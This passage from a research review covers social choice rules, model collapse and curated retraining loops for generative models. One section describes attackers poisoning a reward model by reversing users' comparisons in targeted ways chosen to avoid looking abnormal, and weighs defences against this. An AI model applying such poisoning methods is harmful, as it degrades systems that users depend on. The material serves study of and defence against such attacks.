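Conitzer and colleagues argue that developers should draw on social choice theory, the study of how to turn many people's preferences into a collective decision. They expect this to make systems fairer and more widely accepted, and to reduce the chance that something important gets overlooked.

Their strongest argument is that developers can't avoid choosing a rule. In one of their examples, 23 voters rank three options:

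| Voters | 4 | 4 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | A | B | C | C |
| Second | B | C | C | A | B |
| Third | C | B | A | B | A |

A wins if the voters repeatedly eliminate the option with the fewest first-place votes. B wins under ranked pairs, which starts from the majority's choice in each pair and drops the one with the narrowest majority if these choices form a cycle. C wins under the Borda count, which gives two points for each first-place vote and one for each second-place vote.

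Developers who train one reward model on many people's comparisons already use something close to the Borda count. Halpern and colleagues show that, with unlimited data and a fully flexible model, the learned reward ranks outputs by how often a random person prefers them to a random alternative. This favours outputs that most people find acceptable over ones that divide them.

It also makes the result sensitive to near-copies. Suppose 60% of readers prefer a rhymed poem to a free-verse poem, and a slightly worse copy of the free-verse poem is then added. The rhymed poem averages 1.2 Borda points and the original free-verse poem 1.4, so the free-verse poem now wins, although no reader has changed their mind. This matters for retraining because a model that is losing diversity produces more and more near-copies. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to responses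 in crowded regions. Like the crowding penalty discussed earlier, it depends on a good measure of similarity.

Some voting rules choose a probability distribution instead of a single winner, but this doesn't guarantee coverage of minority preferences. A maximal lottery is a distribution that no other distribution beats in an average majority comparison. It mixes several outputs when majorities form a cycle. When one output beats every other, it puts all the probability on that output, so if 70% of readers prefer a rhyming poem to an unrhymed one, the rhyming poem is always selected.

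Halpern and colleagues developed a more promising method for coverage in 2025. It fits a small set of reward functions whose combined choices match the disagreement in the data. A lottery could take its rewards and shares from this set without anyone first sorting people into groups. However, the shares would then reflect measured preferences rather than negotiation.

### Objections to social choice methods

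One objection comes from Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem. Arrow proved that, with three or more options, a rule must always follow one person if it turns any set of individual rankings into a collective ranking, respects unanimous preferences, and compares two options using only people's rankings of those two. Conitzer and colleagues respond that designers can relax the last condition, as many familiar voting rules do. That makes collective decisions possible, but people must still agree on which rule to use.

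A more practical objection is that training can break the agreed rule. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a reward model with limited flexibility can rank one response above another even though every rater prefers the second. Because the same few parameters have to fit all the comparisons, the best overall fit may contradict a unanimous preference. Even a correct reward may not produce the agreed mix of outputs, because later optimisation can amplify small differences.

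People's stated preferences may also be unstable, particularly on moral questions. Conitzer and colleagues ask whether developers should correct for such effects, and warn that someone could use "corrections" to remove inconvenient feedback.

None of this evidence comes from retraining a model for several generations under a negotiated rule. Huang and colleagues trained each model once, on a fixed constitution. Falahati and colleagues ran up to 50 rounds, but with rewards and shares that no group had negotiated. In a direct test, real groups would agree on a rule, researchers would retrain a model under it for many rounds, and the same groups would be asked at intervals whether they still get outputs they value.

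## Curators who mislead, change their preferences or share data across models

Smoothing, entropy-aware filtering and negotiated curation assume that curators select honestly, that their preferences stay fixed and that a model learns only from its own outputs. Three studies each drop one of these assumptions. Xiukun Wei and Xueru Zhang of Ohio State University co-wrote all three, so the studies are not independent. Each also examines reference data, the main alternative to changing the selection rule.

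### Malicious selections

A company could recruit people to pick bad outputs on a competitor's platform, so that the competitor's next model serves its users worse. Wei and Zhang analyse this case in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*. Honest users select by their reward r, while attackers make a share m of the selections by a different reward r_a. The update is the one for pluralistic curation, with the attackers as the second group. For large pools, the honest users' average of e^r changes in one round by

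(1 − m) · (variance of e^r) / Z + m · (covariance of e^r and e^(r_a)) / Z_a.

Here Z and Z_a are the averages of e^r and e^(r_a) under the current model. The first term is never negative, but the second is negative if the attackers tend to favour what users dislike. Wei and Zhang derive similar bounds for finite pools and conclude that the loop still reaches the users' favourite outputs if the covariance never becomes negative. If it does, they can't guarantee this, and the users' average reward may fall or oscillate.

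Even when the covariance is negative, the model can still move toward the honest readers' preference. Suppose these readers give rhymed poems a reward 2.3 higher than free verse, and attackers with 20% of the picks have the opposite preference. From an even start, the update gives 75% rhymed poems after one round and 87% in the long run. The attackers keep the model from fully matching the readers' preference but don't reverse it.

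In the CIFAR-10 experiment, they did reverse it. The simulated users ranked the ten classes, with airplanes first and trucks last. Each round produced 50,000 images, and a reward model selected 25,000 of them for retraining. Wei and Zhang reversed 20% of the users' pairwise comparisons, either at random or by targeting reversals meant to do as much damage as possible without looking abnormal.

- With honest comparisons, the model drifted towards airplanes.
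- With random reversals, it still made a reasonable share of airplanes and cars, though results varied a lot between runs.
- With targeted reversals, it mostly made images from the three least-liked classes.

A likely reason this differs from the poetry calculation is that the reward model learned from the altered comparisons. It could then misdirect every selection, whereas attackers in the formula control only their own selections. After only one round, the average reward was 6.36 with honest comparisons and between 5.47 and 5.65 under five kinds of targeted attack. An even mix of the ten classes would score 5.5, so the attacks had cancelled almost all of the users' influence.

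Adding real images did not repair this, because it moved the class proportions back towards the even mix of CIFAR-10, not towards airplanes. Real data can't restore users' preferences if it doesn't reflect them. In theory, it only limits the damage. If real data makes up a share α of the training set, the users' average of e^r can fall below its value for real data by at most m/α times the size of the most negative covariance, so halving that share doubles the possible loss.

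Wei and Zhang count this as a failed defence because they judge the model by what users prefer. But the real images helped diversity and coverage, because they kept classes that even selection by honest curators would have removed.

The paper also considers discarding unusual selections, but warns that this could remove the genuine preferences of minority groups.

### Preferences that follow the model

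Wei and colleagues let the users change. They describe each output by a vector of features with length 1, and users' preferences by a vector w of length at most 1. The reward is the inner product of the two, so it is highest when an output's features point in the direction of the preferences. A number τ multiplies the reward before selection, which makes it the inverse of a temperature. After each round, preferences move a fraction β of the way towards the new model's average features:

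w_(t+1) = (1 − β) · w_t + β · (average features of the new model).

Two kinds of output that readers like equally keep their original proportions under a fixed reward, but drifting preferences make this balance unstable. Suppose readers start out indifferent between rhymed poems and free verse, the two kinds share no features, and 51% of the model's poems rhyme. Because readers see slightly more rhyme, they come to prefer it slightly and select more of it. With τ = 1 and β = 0.1, a calculation for large pools gives 53% rhymed poems after 10 rounds, 70% after 20 and 99% after 30.

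Wei and colleagues prove that, without reference data, any output can be an end state where the model produces only that output and users' preferences match it exactly. They also prove that the loop converges to a given output if it starts with a large enough advantage and no other output has the same features. When outputs share no features, the theorem requires that output to have at least 87.5% of the probability already, with preferences close to its features. The paper also states that even a slight advantage eventually wins. The poetry calculation suggests this is plausible, but the theorem does not prove it.

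The experiments don't settle the matter either. When users started out liking only airplanes, the share of airplanes in a CIFAR-10 model's output rose from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds. When they started out liking only cats, the output moved towards cats. But β was 0.01, so preferences could move at most 18% of the way towards anything new over those rounds, and ordinary selection with fixed preferences would have produced much the same result.

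Wei and colleagues prove that the model and its users converge to a single stable state from any starting point if the share of reference data is large enough. The proof uses worst-case bounds that grow extremely fast with τ. At τ = 1, it requires at least 99.7% reference data. At τ = 5, the value used in the main experiments, fewer than one sample in ten billion can be curated.

Much less reference data may be enough. In the poetry example, when the reference data contains equal amounts of both kinds, the loop returns to an even split if the reference share is above τ/(2 + τ). This threshold is 33% at τ = 1 and 71% at τ = 5. In the experiment with 90% reference data, the class proportions stayed nearly even whether users first liked airplanes or cats. This was almost certain to happen, because the reference images alone gave every class 9% of the training set.

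### Choosing the reference data

When there is a single stable state, the platform can design for it. Wei and colleagues propose a method for finding the cheapest reference data that keeps chosen features in the model's output.

1. The platform lists the features to protect and sets a minimum for each, such as 5% birds.
2. It estimates the cost of collecting one sample of each kind of output.
3. It assumes the worst case, in which the curated samples contribute as little as possible to each protected feature. The reference data must then meet the minimum without their help.
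4. For each of many possible values of the reference share α, it finds the cheapest mix that meets all the minimums. This is a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly.
5. It uses the value of α with the lowest total cost.

The worst-case assumption is what makes the problem manageable, since there is no general formula for the stable state. When the protected features are classes, the condition is simply

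α · (share of the class in the reference data) ≥ minimum share.

Wei and colleagues tested the method by requiring at least 8% each of frogs, horses, ships and trucks, and by setting the cost of these images at 25 to 30 times that of airplane images. The table shows the results after 20 rounds.

| Reference data | Share of training set | Cost per round | Shares of the four protected classes |
|---|---|---|---|
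| Even mix | 50% | 41,000 | 5.9–7.7% |
| Even mix | 80% | 65,600 | 9.7–11.3% |
| Designed mix | 33% | 44,043 | 8.4–11.3% |

The designed mix met every minimum for about a third less than the even mix that also met them all. To reach 8% for each of the four protected classes, reference images must make up at least 32% of the training set. The method chose 33%, so almost all of the reference images must show those four classes. The theory gives no minimum to birds, cats, deer or dogs, because the platform didn't list them. The platform must also keep collecting new images every round.

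### Models that train on one another's outputs

Developers often train a language model on instructions and answers that another model wrote. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) studies two models that each train on a mixture of real data, unselected outputs and curated outputs, where some of the outputs come from the other model. The paper defines a model's alignment as its average reward, according to its own users, on a fixed set of test inputs.

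Both models provably settle at a single stable state if each uses enough real data. The proof relies on a loss function with one clear minimum and on limits to how sharply the training data can change when the models change. These conditions are hard to verify for neural networks.

At the stable state, Zhang and colleagues calculate what happens when a developer adds curated data to one model. The effect on that model's alignment is proportional to

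(direction that improves alignment) · S · (direction in which the curated data push the model).

The matrix S represents the feedback through the other model, which can reverse the direction in which curated data push a model. Without this feedback, curated data that push in a good direction improve alignment, at least for a single model whose curation directly targets the measured reward.

For example, suppose curators of a caption-writing model make its captions 1 unit clearer but 1 unit less detailed. An image model trains on these captions, and its images influence the next captions. Through this loop, any loss of detail causes a further loss half as large, and each unit of lost detail also reduces clarity by 0.8 units.

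| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in detail | −1 | −1.5 | −1.75 | −1.88 | −2 |
| Change in clarity | +1 | +0.2 | −0.2 | −0.4 | −0.6 |

A developer who measured clarity after one round would conclude that the curation had worked. Zhang and colleagues give a similar example with a text model and an image model, but the theorem doesn't apply to it. With their numbers, one component of the models' state grows by a factor of 1.64 each time it passes through both models, so retraining would never reach the stable state they analyse. The caption example does reach a stable state, and the reversal still occurs there.

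They also simulated two simple models with 24 parameters each, looking closely at one case where the models influenced each other weakly and one where they did so strongly. More curation of the first model improved its own alignment in both cases. It improved the second model's alignment when the influence was weak but worsened it when the influence was strong.

The experimenters trained two image models on CIFAR-10, one for users who liked warm colours and one for users who liked cool colours. Each model began with half real and half curated images per round. They then added 2,000 curated images to the 8,000 that the warm model used, which raised its curated share to 60%. They did this in six settings with different amounts of exchange and compared the rewards after 54 rounds.

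- When at most 30% of the warm model's curated images came from the cool model, extra curation raised the warm model's own reward.
- In the setting where the warm model took a larger share from the cool model while giving less back, extra curation lowered its own reward and raised the cool model's.
- When the cool model got all its curated images from the warm model, and the warm model took none in return, extra curation of the warm model lowered the cool model's reward.
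- When both models took most of their curated images from each other, both rewards stayed low and extra curation made little difference.

The extra images also lowered the warm model's share of real data from 50% to 40%, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of adding those images from the effect of using a smaller share of real data. The rewards were also extreme. A nearly single-coloured image scored best, and in some settings many images lost any recognisable subject. Zhang and colleagues describe the experiments as stress tests that show the reversal can happen but don't measure how often it does.

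Developers may also miss these effects if they test a model only on its intended task. In another experiment, two small language models, one for summarising long articles and one for paraphrasing short texts, trained only on each other's outputs. Each model's reward on its own task hardly changed, but its reward on the other model's inputs improved.

### Reference data as the main alternative

Researchers began using reference data before anyone studied curators in the loop. An early proof showed that models retrained on unselected outputs remain stable if at most one third of the training data is synthetic. Ferbach and colleagues extended this result to any synthetic fraction below 100%, provided the best available model is close enough to the real data.

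They also proved a limit for selected outputs. An output's selection weight can't exceed the pool size K. Suppose the loop starts at the reference distribution and the reference share α is greater than (K − 1)/K. No output can then become more than

α / (1 − (1 − α) · K)

times as likely as it is in the reference data. With pools of four, this factor is 4 for 80% reference data and 1.5 for 90%. At 75% or less the theorem gives no limit. In the CIFAR-10 run that kept the classes roughly even, two thirds of the data were real. With pools of about 20 images, the theorem would have required more than 95%, so here too the loop was steadier than the proof guarantees.

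*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) studies retraining without curators. As Zhang and colleagues summarise it, the paper argues that developers can prevent collapse by accumulating synthetic data alongside real data instead of replacing the old data in every round.

Accumulation gives weaker protection once a curator selects the new outputs, because the original data's share keeps shrinking. Suppose every round adds as many selected poems as there were at the start, and the curator's reward for rhymed poems is 2.3 higher. Free verse would fall from 50% of the dataset to about 7% after 10 rounds and just under 2% after 50. In the earlier example without accumulation, 10 rounds left about one free-verse poem in 10 billion. Accumulation therefore greatly slows the loss of free verse, but only a fixed share of reference data sets a permanent minimum.

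That minimum also depends on what the reference data contain. If 1% of the reference poems are free verse and reference data make up 10% of the training set, the guaranteed share of free verse is 0.1%. A group whose favourite outputs are missing from the reference data gets no guarantee.

Reference data are less neutral than CIFAR-10 suggests. Its creators made its ten classes equally common, so mixing it in pulls the model towards an even split. Web collections aren't balanced this way. They overrepresent people who publish a lot, and filters may have removed much of the rest. Ferbach and colleagues also cite evidence that LAION-5B, a very large collection of web images, already contains synthetic images. Adding such "real" data may therefore bring earlier curators' choices back into the loop.

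Ferbach and colleagues also allow the reference data to come from the initial model. This needs no new human data, but it preserves that model's existing biases and omissions. In Wei and colleagues' method, the platform decides which features deserve a minimum. Using reference data therefore still requires deciding whose values count. The curators in a negotiation could decide the reference mix along with the selection rule.

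Fixed reference data also counteract every change in preferences, whether the model caused it or people changed their minds for good reasons. An agreement would therefore need to set a date for reviewing the data.

### Which failures the three remedies might resist

The following comparisons are inferences from the update rules, not test results.

Suppose that a reward model makes every selection, and attackers have manipulated it to rate free verse 2.3 higher than rhymed poems, although all readers prefer rhyme. The table shows how much rhyme would remain in the long run.

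| Remedy | Rhymed poems in the long run |
|---|---|
| None, or a higher fixed temperature | 0% |
| Entropy bonus, λ = 0.1 | Almost 0% |
| Entropy bonus, λ = 0.5 | 1% |
| Crowding penalty with a suitable kernel | 9% |
| 10% reference data, half of them rhymed | 5.5% |
| 50% reference data, half of them rhymed | 27% |

A higher temperature only slows the damage, which could give a developer time to notice it. The crowding penalty and a strong entropy bonus keep some rhyme because they limit how far any reward can push the model, but they would limit an honest curator's reward in the same way.

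Pluralistic curation could limit an attack better, provided the attackers form a separate group and can't alter the other groups' rewards. In the earlier example, attackers with 20% of the picks got 13% of the output, and would get 22% if they always chose free verse when they could, so their influence stays close to their share. But the rule protects attackers in the same way as a sincere minority, so negotiators would have to decide who may join and how to check that a group's members are real.

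Drifting preferences are a greater threat to the lottery, which relies on groups continuing to want different things. If both groups' preferences drift towards the whole model's average output, they also drift towards each other, and leakage rises. As with a higher temperature, a minority then needs a larger share of the picks to survive. Eventually both groups would have the same preference, and the lottery would act like a single reward. The groups might stay distinct if each mostly saw the outputs its own members had chosen. Regular renegotiation wouldn't help much, since the groups would report preferences already shaped by the model.

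Smoothing and entropy bonuses can counteract drift if they are strong enough relative to the selection. In the example of two kinds of poem that readers at first like equally, a crowding penalty keeps both kinds equally common if τ is below 2. At τ = 5, a small initial advantage for one kind grows until the split is about 99:1. An entropy bonus keeps both kinds equally common if λ is greater than τ/2. Filtering for varied text would do less, because a model that writes only rhymed poems can still write varied ones.

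None of the selection rules directly controls training data from another model that bypass them. A perplexity filter applied to the whole pool may even favour such data, since a model tends to assign higher perplexity to another model's outputs than to its own. This could restore lost variety or import the preferences of the other model's users. Negotiated curation would help only if the agreement also covered how much data the models exchange, which would bring the other developer and its users into the negotiations.
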